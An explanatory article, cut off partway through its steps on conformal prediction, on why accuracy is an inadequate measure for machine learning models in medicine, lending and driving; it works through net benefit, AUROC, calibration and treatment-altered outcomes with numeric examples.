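# Measuring whether machine learning models can be trusted in cars, finance and healthcare: what accuracy leaves out

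## What does accuracy measure, and what else can a model be asked to show?

In machine learning, a developer fits a mathematical model to past cases instead of writing a program's rules by hand. Carmakers use such models to find pedestrians in camera images, banks use them to estimate which borrowers will default, and hospitals use them to pick out scans that may show a tumor. The usual measure of a model's performance is accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly. The computer scientist Jeannette Wing, in *Trustworthy AI* (2020), called accuracy the field's "gold standard" and argued that a trustworthy system also needs properties such as safety, robustness and fairness, which can conflict. Researchers have found ways to measure several of these properties, but not all of them.

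### From examples to decisions

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes. In medicine and lending there are often two classes, the event (such as an illness or a default) and its absence. To train a classifier, the developer gathers cases with known outcomes and runs a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those outcomes. A model with enough internal numbers can memorize these cases, so doing well on them proves little. The developer therefore holds some cases back from training as a test set. Raschka's tutorial describes the three steps as training the model on the training data, having it predict the labels of the test set, and counting the wrong predictions.

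According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), scoring on shared test sets, or benchmarks, has become the dominant way to evaluate models, and the case for a new algorithm rests largely on whether it beats the best earlier score. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt discusses critics who object that competition spoils the measure, because developers end up building models that suit the test set. Even an unspoiled score measures only how often the model is right on cases like those in the test set. If the test cases come from the same hospital and the same years as the training cases, the score doesn't show how well the model would do at other hospitals or in later years. Testing a finished model on data from another place, period or setting is called external validation.

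Most classifiers estimate a probability, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, the probability at or above which a case is flagged and acted on. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery, often with a threshold of 10%. This threshold means accepting up to nine advanced operations on benign tumors for each one on a malignant tumor. Clinicians consulted from several countries gave thresholds ranging from 5% to 40%. At 5%, they would accept up to 19 needless operations per malignant tumor, and at 40%, up to three for every two. Changing the threshold changes the decisions and the accuracy, even though the model and its probabilities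 stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues therefore argue that the threshold should be based on the medical consequences of each kind of error, not chosen to maximize a statistic.

### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

Once there is a threshold, every case ends in one of four ways, and a table of the four counts is the model's confusion matrix. Suppose that a clinic screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 are ill:

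| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 true positives | 990 false positives | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 false negatives | 8,910 true negatives | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The prevalence, the share of people who are ill, is 100 / 10,000, or 1%. The other rates follow from the same counts:

- Accuracy is (90 + 8,910) / 10,000 = 90%.
- Sensitivity, the share of ill people whom the model flags, is 90 / 100 = 90%. Machine learning papers usually call it recall.
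- Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the model leaves unflagged, is 8,910 / 9,900 = 90%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 90 / 1,080 = 8.3%. Its other name is precision.

Three of the four rates are 90%, but eleven of every twelve people the model flags are healthy. Healthy people outnumber ill people by 99 to 1, so the model flags far more people when it wrongly flags 10% of the healthy than when it correctly flags 90% of the ill. If 1,000 of the 10,000 people were ill and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, it would flag 900 ill and 900 healthy people. The positive predictive value would be 50%, while accuracy would stay at 90%.

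Accuracy is in fact a weighted average of two of the other rates:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 1%, specificity has 99% of the weight in accuracy, so the model's performance on ill people hardly affects it. A rule that flags nobody misses every illness, but its accuracy in this clinic is 99%, nine points higher than the model's. A more serious comparison has to weigh missed illnesses and false alarms by the harm they do. A measure called net benefit is designed for this.

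All of these rates depend on the threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) depends only on the order in which the model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen event than to a randomly chosen non-event. Suppose a model gives two ill people estimates of 0.8 and 0.3, and three healthy people estimates of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The ill person has the higher estimate in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy person, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that ranks at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The curve in the name plots sensitivity against one minus specificity at every possible threshold, and the area under it equals this probability.

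In an external validation on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of the model's probabilities by 100 would leave their order, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. But no woman could then reach the 10% threshold, so the model would advise against advanced surgery for all of them. They also hold that no AUROC is high enough to label a model useful, because the measure doesn't account for how serious different errors are.

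### Trust and trustworthiness

People often describe the properties that accuracy leaves out as matters of "trust", which can confuse trust with trustworthiness. Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues note in *Benchmarking Trust* that sociologists disagree on whether trust is an attitude, an intention or a behavior, but in each case studying it means studying people. Trustworthiness is the degree to which reliance on a model is justified for a stated use, whether or not anyone relies on it. Toreini and Aitken (2020) make much the same distinction in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, where they describe trustworthy systems as those "whose properties justify that people place trust in them".

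People can easily trust a system that doesn't deserve it, or distrust one that does. A driver may trust a lane-keeping system that fails in heavy rain, and a doctor may ignore a well-tested model out of habit. A survey of how confident users feel is therefore no evidence that a system deserves their confidence. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, asks that people be told the risks and benefits of such systems rather than urging the public to trust them broadly. The committee observes that fast-moving products can reach the market on the assumption that they perform well until failures appear, and it wants manufacturers to demonstrate sufficient safety before broad use.

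Researchers use the terms more loosely. Rutinowski and colleagues define "trust in machine learning" as a combination of fair data use, robust performance, integrity, explainable decisions and safe handling of confidential information. These are all properties of a model or its data, so the definition describes trustworthiness rather than trust.

### The lists of properties

Several bodies have tried to say which properties make reliance justified. The main American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework, which organizations adopt voluntarily, names seven characteristics in the chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023). In Europe, an expert group that the European Commission had set up published seven requirements in 2019. Academic surveys have added their own versions. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021),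 in a survey also titled *Trustworthy AI*, review eight properties and sort them into technical and ethical ones. Four of the lists line up roughly as follows:

| Concern | NIST | EU expert group | Li and colleagues | Rutinowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance that holds up | valid and reliable | technical robustness and safety | robustness, generalization, reproducibility | robustness |
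| Absence of harm | safe | technical robustness and safety | no separate entry | no separate entry |
| Resistance to attack and tampering | secure and resilient | technical robustness and safety | robustness | integrity |
| Protection of personal data | privacy-enhanced | privacy and data governance | privacy | safety |
| Equal treatment | fair, with harmful bias managed | diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | fairness | fairness |
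| Explanation and disclosure | explainable and interpretable; transparent | transparency | explainability, transparency | explainability |
| Responsibility | accountable | accountability | accountability | no separate entry |
| Human control and wider effects | no separate entry | human agency and oversight; societal and environmental well-being | no separate entry | no separate entry |

*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) compares NIST's list with those of the EU group and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, and finds nine shared terms: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and transparency. These schemes still include accuracy. NIST places it under "valid and reliable", which it treats as the basis for the other characteristics, and asks that every accuracy figure come with a realistic test set that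 represents the expected conditions of use.

NIST's list may change. According to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and NIST is revising the framework. The seven characteristics remain in use for now. Guidance that NIST proposed in April 2026 for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, adopts them as defined in the framework.

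Sources that agree on the words still disagree about some of their meanings, most of all that of "safety". NIST considers a system safe if, under defined conditions, it does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". Rutinowski and colleagues define safety as the protection of confidential models and data from unauthorized access. By their definition, a self-driving car that hits pedestrians but leaks no data would count as safe. They do not follow this definition strictly, since their checklist of safety risks includes both insufficient access control and erroneous decisions with critical consequences.

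"Robustness" is nearly as ambiguous. Rutinowski and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies, most of which did not define the term. It can refer to performance on ordinary held-out data, on noisy images, or on inputs altered by an attacker, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) separates reliability from resilience within robustness and criticizes the literature for conflating them. *The S.A.F.E. score*, a proposal for measuring the trustworthiness of financial models, uses "sustainability" to mean robustness to anomalous data, not environmental impact. Anyone who reads that a model is "safe", "robust" or "sustainable" has to find out which test the claim is based on.

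### Why credit and insurance belong here

Engineers usually reserve the term "safety-critical" for systems whose failure can injure or kill. Cars and medical devices qualify, and each has a safety regulator in the United States. A credit score does not directly injure anyone. NIST's definition of safety does mention property, but the better reason to group lending and insurance with cars and medicine is that a loan applicant, like a patient or a pedestrian, did not choose the model and is harmed by its mistakes. One flaw repeats across every case the model handles. Mistakes can also be hard to detect. For example, a bank that turns down an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid. Li and colleagues include both biased loan decisions and loss of life in the same range of harms from AI systems that fail the people who depend on them.

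The grouping has limits. A lender can reverse a wrong refusal or pay compensation for it, but nobody can reverse or make up for a fatal crash, so different properties matter most in lending and driving. Fairness and explanation are especially important in lending. A rejected applicant wants to know the reason and what would change the outcome, while the bank's managers want explanations to help them find defects in the model. For a system that detects pedestrians, performance at night and in rain matters most. NIST notes that its characteristics rarely all apply in every setting.

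### What has a number and what has a paper trail

Some of the listed properties can be measured, as accuracy can. Evaluators can compare a model's estimated probabilities with how often the events occur, record how far its performance falls when images get darker, calculate the gap in error rates between men and women, or test how well an attacker guesses whether a person's record was in the training data. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) reviewed 183 publications and concluded that technical requirements such as robustness have established metrics and test procedures, while human-centered ones require ethical, legal and cultural judgment.

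Rutinowski and colleagues' tables of earlier work give a rough idea of how unevenly metrics are spread across these properties. They count a metric in five of nine works on robustness, four of eleven on fairness, two of seven on integrity, one of twelve on explainability and none of nine on safety, by which they mean confidentiality. The selection is small and favors influential papers. The count of zero is also too low, because one of the nine safety works concerns differential privacy, which sets a numerical limit on how much a model's output may depend on any one person's record.

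Kowald and colleagues define accountability as understanding who is responsible for a system's decisions, which counting errors on a test set cannot establish. An assessor looks for a named person or office responsible for the model, records of where the training data came from and who changed what, and a working procedure for complaints and corrections. Model cards, short standard documents that describe a model's intended use and test results, provide part of this evidence.

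Documentation can show only part of human oversight. Kowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In one, a person can intervene in each decision, as when a physician reviews a suggested diagnosis. In the other, a person monitors the system and steps in only when needed, as when a remote operator watches over a self-driving car. A hospital can document that the physician's review takes place, but finding out whether the physician notices when the model is wrong requires counting errors again, this time for the physician and the model together.

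## When does an accurate model still lead to bad decisions?

An accurate model can still lead to bad decisions if the event is rare, if one kind of error does more harm than the other, if the probabilities behind the decisions are wrong, or if acting on a prediction changes the outcome. Yet accuracy is still the measure that machine learning researchers report most. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify the measures reported in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy appeared in more than half of the papers on two-class models at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, AUROC was more common.

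### Rare events

In the clinic that screens 10,000 people, the rule that flags nobody is 99% accurate but finds no illness, while the model is 90% accurate. Both are right about the same 8,910 healthy people. Of the 1,080 people the model flags, it is right about the 90 who are ill, and the rule is right about the 990 who are healthy. So a model is more accurate than the rule only if its positive predictive value is above 50%, meaning that more than half the people it flags are ill. With a sensitivity of 90%, this model would need a specificity above 99.1%.

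Researchers have proposed measures that correct for rarity. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 50% for the rule and 90% for the model, which seems more sensible. But it weighs missed illnesses against false alarms in a ratio that nobody at the clinic chose. One percentage point of sensitivity is one ill person here, and one point of specificity is 99 healthy people, so balanced accuracy stays the same if the model finds one more illness but raises 99 more false alarms. In a clinic where half the patients were ill, one more false alarm would be enough to offset finding one more illness.

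The F1 score, another popular measure, is the harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. For the clinic's model, this is 180 / 1,180, or 0.15. The formula leaves out true negatives, so the number of healthy people the model correctly identifies does not affect the score.

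### The price of each error

Van Calster and colleagues think rarity has had more attention than it deserves. The harm of missing an illness can't be worked out from how rare it is in a population, because that harm depends on the decision being made.

Net benefit gets the relative harm of the two errors from the decision threshold. Suppose a doctor is just willing to treat a patient whose probability of illness is t. At that point the expected gain (t times the benefit of treating an ill person) equals the expected loss (1 − t times the harm of treating a healthy one). The harm of a false positive is therefore t/(1 − t) times the benefit of a true positive. With n for the number of people assessed:

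net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

At a threshold of 5%, a false positive costs 1/19 of a true positive, and at 10% it costs 1/9. If the clinic keeps the model's flags as they are and changes only this exchange rate, the results are:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Net benefit at t = 5% | Net benefit at t = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the model | 90% | 0.004 | −0.002 |
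| Flag everyone | 1% | −0.042 | −0.100 |

A clinic that would accept 19 false alarms for each illness found (a threshold of 5%) should follow the model, but one that would accept only nine (a threshold of 10%) does better to flag nobody. Net benefit is measured in true positives per person, so the model's result at 5% is worth as much as finding 38 ill people among the 10,000 with no false alarms. Acting on the flags does more good than harm as long as the share that are correct, called the positive predictive value, is above the threshold. That share is 8.3% for this model, so its net benefit is negative at any higher threshold.

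Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give an example in which ranking the options by accuracy puts them in the wrong order. They imagine 100 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen, a substance in the blood that can point to cancer, and 25 of the men have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker is high in 72 of the men, including 22 of the 25. If sending a man for biopsy counts as predicting aggressive cancer, and not sending him counts as predicting none, then sending nobody is 75% accurate, following the marker is 47% accurate, and sending everyone is 25% accurate. Suppose a urologist would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive cancer, which is a threshold of 10%. Net benefit is then 0 for sending nobody, 0.164 for following the marker and 0.167 for sending everyone, which reverses the ranking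 by accuracy.

The gap between the last two is small, but Vickers and colleagues would still choose the one with the higher net benefit, just as a merchant who can make only one of two deals takes the more profitable one. They also account for the burden of the test itself. If doctors with a perfect scanner would order at most 30 scans to find one cancer, they should subtract 1/30, or 0.033, from the net benefit of any model that needs the scan.

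At a threshold of 50%, the exchange rate is 1, and net benefit equals accuracy minus the share of people without the event. Flores and colleagues therefore describe accuracy as a special case of net benefit that is justified only when both errors are equally harmful. Judging a criminal sentencing model by its accuracy would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer may lead to death and a needless treatment to erectile dysfunction, which few people would consider equally bad.

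### Better scores from worse probabilities

Suppose that 100 patients each have a 30% chance of being ill, and that doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is 10% or above. If a model correctly gives every patient a 30% risk, the doctors treat all 100, and the model's accuracy is 30%. If a model wrongly gives every patient a 5% risk, they treat nobody, and its accuracy is 70%. Yet the correct model has the higher net benefit, 0.22 compared with 0.

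Statisticians call a measure proper if wrong probabilities cannot, on average, score better than the correct ones. It is strictly proper if wrong probabilities always score worse on average, and semi-proper if they can tie. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for an event, 0 for none), so lower is better. It is strictly proper, and in this example it is 0.21 for the correct model and 0.27 for the wrong one. AUROC and net benefit are semi-proper, because AUROC depends only on the ranking and net benefit depends only on who is above the threshold.

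*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster et al., 2025) applies two tests to 32 measures. The first is whether a measure is proper. The second is whether it deals purely with statistical performance or, if it is meant to assess decisions, correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures passed both tests, including AUROC, the Brier score, net benefit and six measures of calibration (the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies). Fourteen passed only one, including accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and nine others that failed only on properness. F1 was the only measure to fail both. Accuracy becomes semi-proper at a threshold of 50%, and F1 at a threshold equal to the prevalence, but doctors rarely have a reason to use either threshold.

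Van Calster and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew every person's true probability. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people, about 30% of whom had the event, and set the treatment threshold at 10%. Classifying people by their true probabilities gave an average accuracy of 0.41. The most accurate of ten distorted versions reached 0.74. That version cut every probability below 50% to a tenth of its true value and raised the rest to close to 100%, so a person with a 40% risk appeared to have a 4% risk and went untreated. This in effect moved the cutoff from 10% to 50%, where accuracy is highest. Net benefit fell from 0.231 to 0.096, far below the roughly 0.227 that doctors would achieve by treating everyone. Another distortion raised F1 from 0.500 to 0.563 but lowered net benefit to 0.183.

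Van Calster and colleagues evaluated ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, on 894 women. A 10% threshold gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 296 true negatives and 20 false negatives. Accuracy was 710/894, or 0.79, and net benefit was 0.44, compared with about 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. That difference is small, but ADNEX would spare 296 women needless advanced surgery while missing 20 malignant tumors. If nine needless operations count as much as one missed tumor, sparing those 296 women offsets about 33 missed tumors, which is more than the 20 ADNEX would miss.

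ADNEX's probabilities were too low for these women, 23% more of whom had malignant tumors than the model implied. The researchers corrected the probabilities with a simple statistical adjustment that kept their order:

| Measure | Original ADNEX | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Sensitivity | 0.954 | 0.984 |
| Specificity | 0.643 | 0.415 |
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
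| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The correction lifted more women above the 10% threshold. Going by the reported rates, the model then flagged about 13 more malignant tumors and about 105 more benign ones. If finding one malignant tumor is worth nine false alarms, that is a slight gain. But accuracy fell by ten percentage points, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have kept the wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues fitted and tested the correction on the same women, so new patients might not see even this small improvement.

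### What AUROC can settle

Some researchers also distrust AUROC when events are rare. The clinic's model has high sensitivity and specificity, so its AUROC would be high even though eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. These researchers prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC is only meant to measure ranking, which it does whether events are rare or common. The precision-recall area changes with prevalence and leaves out true negatives, which are people spared a needless treatment.

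McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the two measures weight ranking mistakes differently. They define a mistake as a pair of neighbors in the model's ranking in which the person without the event scores higher than the person with it. Correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the precision-recall area more if the pair is near the top of the ranking. The precision-recall area therefore suits a service that can act only on the highest scores and for which false alarms do serious harm. If a missed event is the more harmful error, mistakes lower in the ranking matter more, however rare the event is. They also prove that choosing models by the precision-recall area can favor groups in which the event is common over groups in which it is rare.

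AUROC is defensible as a measure of ranking, but comparing two models' AUROCs is harder to interpret. Flores and colleagues discuss the statistician David Hand's objection that, for a calibrated model, AUROC can be rewritten as an average of the losses at many thresholds, where the model's own scores determine how much each threshold counts. AUROC therefore weighs missed events against false alarms differently for two models with different scores, and no doctor or judge chose either weighting.

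In a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues object that AUROC covers all thresholds, while doctors work within a limited range. They would compute AUROC or average net benefit only within that range. Van Calster and colleagues advise against the usual restricted AUROC, which keeps only the part of the curve above some minimum sensitivity or specificity. Requiring 90% sensitivity can correspond to very different thresholds, depending on the prevalence and the rest of the curve, and so to very different views of how harmful a false alarm is. Van Calster and colleagues have the better argument on this point, and average net benefit avoids the problem.

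A low AUROC is useful to a developer because it suggests that the model needs better predictors, but AUROC isn't enough to decide which model a hospital should use. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.61. The model with the higher AUROC ranked patients better but gave less reliable probabilities, and neither fact shows which model would lead to better decisions.

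### Who sets the exchange rate?

Net benefit requires a figure for the relative harm of errors, and people often disagree about that figure. Vickers and colleagues accept that this exchange rate is subjective, so they compute net benefit at every threshold that a reasonable person might hold and plot the results next to those for treating everyone and treating nobody. The plot is called a decision curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labeling the axes "benefit" and "preference", since many readers misunderstand them.

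Finding a reasonable range is easier than finding the right threshold. In the prostate example, a urologist rules out thresholds below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and the risk of cancer should be higher than that. The urologist also can't imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%. Within this range, the blood marker does better than biopsying everyone only at thresholds above about 11%, so whether to use it depends on one's preferences. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the whole range that the consulted clinicians gave, so their disagreement doesn't affect whether it is worth using.

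A decision curve can also reveal a weakness in a well-known model. Vickers and colleagues cite a British comparison of two models for cardiovascular disease, in which the Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less at one widely used threshold. The newer QRISK model, built on British data, did better.

Vickers and colleagues say that if doctors have no idea what the threshold should be, the model's probabilities are of no use to them anyway. That is fair for a model meant to guide a yes-or-no decision, but it helps less when experts have firm views that differ. For example, different authorities recommend tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer, from a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four models on breast cancer data, one of which they had tuned to a threshold of 2%. The Brier score, which averages the losses over all possible thresholds, ranked the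 tuned model last, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. When they averaged the same kind of loss only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the tuned model came first. A strictly proper measure can therefore pick the wrong model for a particular decision if most of the thresholds it covers are ones that no doctor would use.

Averaging over a range still requires people to agree on the range. Patients with prostate cancer may agree on the value of survival but not on how bad the side effects of treatment are. Flores and colleagues point out that net benefit gives a true positive the same value for all of them. According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" changes the size of the difference in net benefit between two models, though not which of them is better. In lending, the bank bears the loss when a borrower defaults, while the applicant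 bears much of the harm of a wrongful refusal, so a threshold that suits the bank may not suit the applicant.

These are real weaknesses, but accuracy has all of them too. It treats every error as equally bad, and a reader who sees only "90% accurate" can't notice or dispute that assumption.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

All of these measures compare predictions with outcomes and treat the outcomes as given, but doctors change the outcomes once they act on a model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and then treats only the patients with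 slow-growing tumors, who have the best prospects. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's scores. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, that radiotherapy makes no difference to survival with slow-growing tumors, and that the model predicts survival for slow-growing tumors and death for fast-growing ones:

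| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumors treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumors | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumors | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients have died, and the model looks better on both measures because their deaths made its predictions come true. Net benefit calculated from the hospital's old records would not have shown the harm either, because the formula counts every true positive equally, whether or not the treatment helps that person.

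A model can also lead to good decisions that lower its measured accuracy. Suppose doctors begin to give a cholesterol-lowering drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, none of whom took it before. If the drug works, it prevents many of the predicted heart attacks, the gap in heart attack rates between high-risk and low-risk people narrows, and AUROC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its falling score would end a policy that saved lives.

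van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that both cases occur in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating either everyone or nobody. In simulations, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUROC in some cases, without unusually strong treatment effects. The researchers also have a result about calibration. If a model's probabilities match the outcomes both in the old records and after doctors start using it, then either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for people to whom it made no difference. A perfect record before and after would mean that the model had been useless for deciding on treatment.

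The proofs do not cover features with many values or past policies that already varied between patients. The radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical, but doctors do use real models in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with poor prospects a treatment that is expected to be futile. Whether such a score does harm depends on what the treatment would have done for the patients who no longer get it, which can't be determined from records of how well the score predicted survival. Comparing survival before and after the score's introduction is not much more reliable, since other aspects of care may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer to give the model to a randomly chosen group of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

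## Are the model's probabilities right, and does it know when it may be wrong?

A decision threshold is useful only if the model's probabilities are right. In a British validation study of two million patients, versions of the Framingham and QRISK models of cardiovascular risk ranked people almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.776 and 0.771. But Framingham overestimated risk, so at the usual 20% treatment threshold it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while QRISK selected 110. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, use this case to show that a model with a slightly better AUROC can still lead to overtreatment.

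### Four levels of calibration

Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose a model estimates a 90% probability of some event for each of 100 people, and the event happens to 70 of them. It estimates 10% for each of another 100 people, and the event happens to 10 of them. With a threshold of 50%, the model is right about 70 people in the first group and 90 in the second, so its accuracy is 80%.

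Van Calster and colleagues describe four levels of calibration, each stricter than the last. Mean calibration requires only that the average estimate equal the overall event rate. The model's estimates add up to 90 + 10 = 100 events, but 80 occurred, so the ratio of observed to expected events is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means the estimates are too high on average.

Weak calibration also requires the right amount of spread. To check it, a statistician converts each estimate p to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fits the line

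log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the estimate

The number b is the calibration slope. It should be 1, but in the example it is 0.69. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too close to 0% or 100%, which often happens when a developer fits a complicated model to too little data. A model for blocked heart arteries, built on patients from 18 European and American centers, had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it in Innsbruck.

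Moderate calibration means that x% of the people given an estimate of x% have the event, for every x. Evaluators check this with a calibration plot, which shows the observed frequency against the estimated probability. Perfectly calibrated estimates lie on the diagonal. Here the 10% group lies on it, but the 90% group is 20 points below it because only 70% of that group had the event. One suggested minimum for a precise curve is 200 people with the event and 200 without.

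Strong calibration requires the estimates to be right for every combination of the model's inputs. Suppose the 100 people with an estimate of 10% are 50 men and 50 women, and one man and nine women have the event. The estimate is right for the whole group, but the rate is 2% for men and 18% for women. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unachievable in practice. Evaluators can still plot calibration separately for subgroups chosen in advance, as they did for ADNEX by menopausal status, and these plots also serve as a test of fairness.

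### Calibration as a single number

Machine learning researchers usually report the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort cases into bins by estimated probability, take the gap between the average estimate and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of cases. In the example:

ECE = (100/200) × |0.90 − 0.70| + (100/200) × |0.10 − 0.10| = 0.10

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the bins. Suppose 100 people have an estimate of 62% and 72 of them have the event, while another 100 have an estimate of 68% and 58 have the event. A bin from 60% to 70% contains both groups, and its average estimate and observed frequency are both 65%, so the ECE is 0. Bins half as wide separate the groups, and the ECE is 0.10. But narrower bins hold fewer people, so chance affects the result more. With one person per bin, even a correct estimate of 70% would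 count as an error of 0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it didn't.

The measure also has two versions. The one above compares the probability of the event with how often it happens. Researchers in image classification usually compare the model's confidence, meaning the probability of the class it chose, with its accuracy, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). In the example, the model is 90% confident about each of the 200 people and right about 80% of them, so this version is also 0.10.

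The Brier score, which averages the squared differences between estimates and outcomes, needs no bins. It is 0.17 for this model and would be 0.15 if the first group's estimate were the correct 70%. But it combines calibration with the ability to separate people who will have the event from those who won't, and it depends on prevalence. A model that gives everyone the prevalence as their estimate scores 0.25 when half the people have the event and about 0.01 when 1% do. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the calibration plot over any single number because the plot can show, for example, that a model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones, which a single number can't.

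### Correcting the probabilities

A developer can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. To recalibrate, the developer uses fresh cases with known outcomes to fit a function that turns the model's estimates into better ones. Platt scaling uses the line above, with both a and b. In the example, it changes 90% to 70% and leaves 10% alone, which is exactly right.

Temperature scaling, a simpler method, divides all the log-odds by one number. It can make every estimate more or less extreme but can't treat the two groups differently. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues that introduced it, found that modern neural networks are often overconfident, according to the summary in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026). In the example, the best fit is 80% for the first group and 20% for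 the second. Confidence and accuracy are then both 80%, so the confidence version of ECE falls to zero. But both probabilities are ten points too high, so the event version is still 0.10. Readers therefore need to know which version was used to interpret a reported ECE.

Neither method can improve AUROC, and recalibration can make calibration worse. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) fitted corrections for five chronic kidney disease models on 60 patients and tested them on 61. Platt scaling raised one model's ECE from 0.031 to 0.307. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a line, lowered the same model's ECE to 0.015. With so few patients, both results are weak evidence about how the methods perform in general.

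### Noise and lack of knowledge

A model can give two patients the same 50% risk of illness for different reasons. For one, the training data may contain thousands of similar people, half of whom fell ill. This uncertainty comes from noise in the data (aleatoric uncertainty), and data from more such people won't reduce it, though a new blood test might. For the other, the training data may contain nobody similar. This uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and more data would reduce it. A doctor might accept the first estimate and order more tests for the second patient, but can't distinguish the two cases from the probability alone.

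Developers often use an ensemble to distinguish noise in the data from gaps in what a model has learned. They train several networks from different random starting values, average their estimates, and treat disagreement as a sign of gaps. If five networks all estimate 50%, the uncertainty probably comes from noise. If their estimates range from 5% to 95%, the training data was not enough to determine the probability. This is only a rule of thumb, since networks trained on the same data can all be wrong in the same way.

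### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction offers something firmer. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, which works like this with 99 calibration cases:

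1. Set aside 99 cases with known outcomes that played no part in training.
2. Give each case a score, equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
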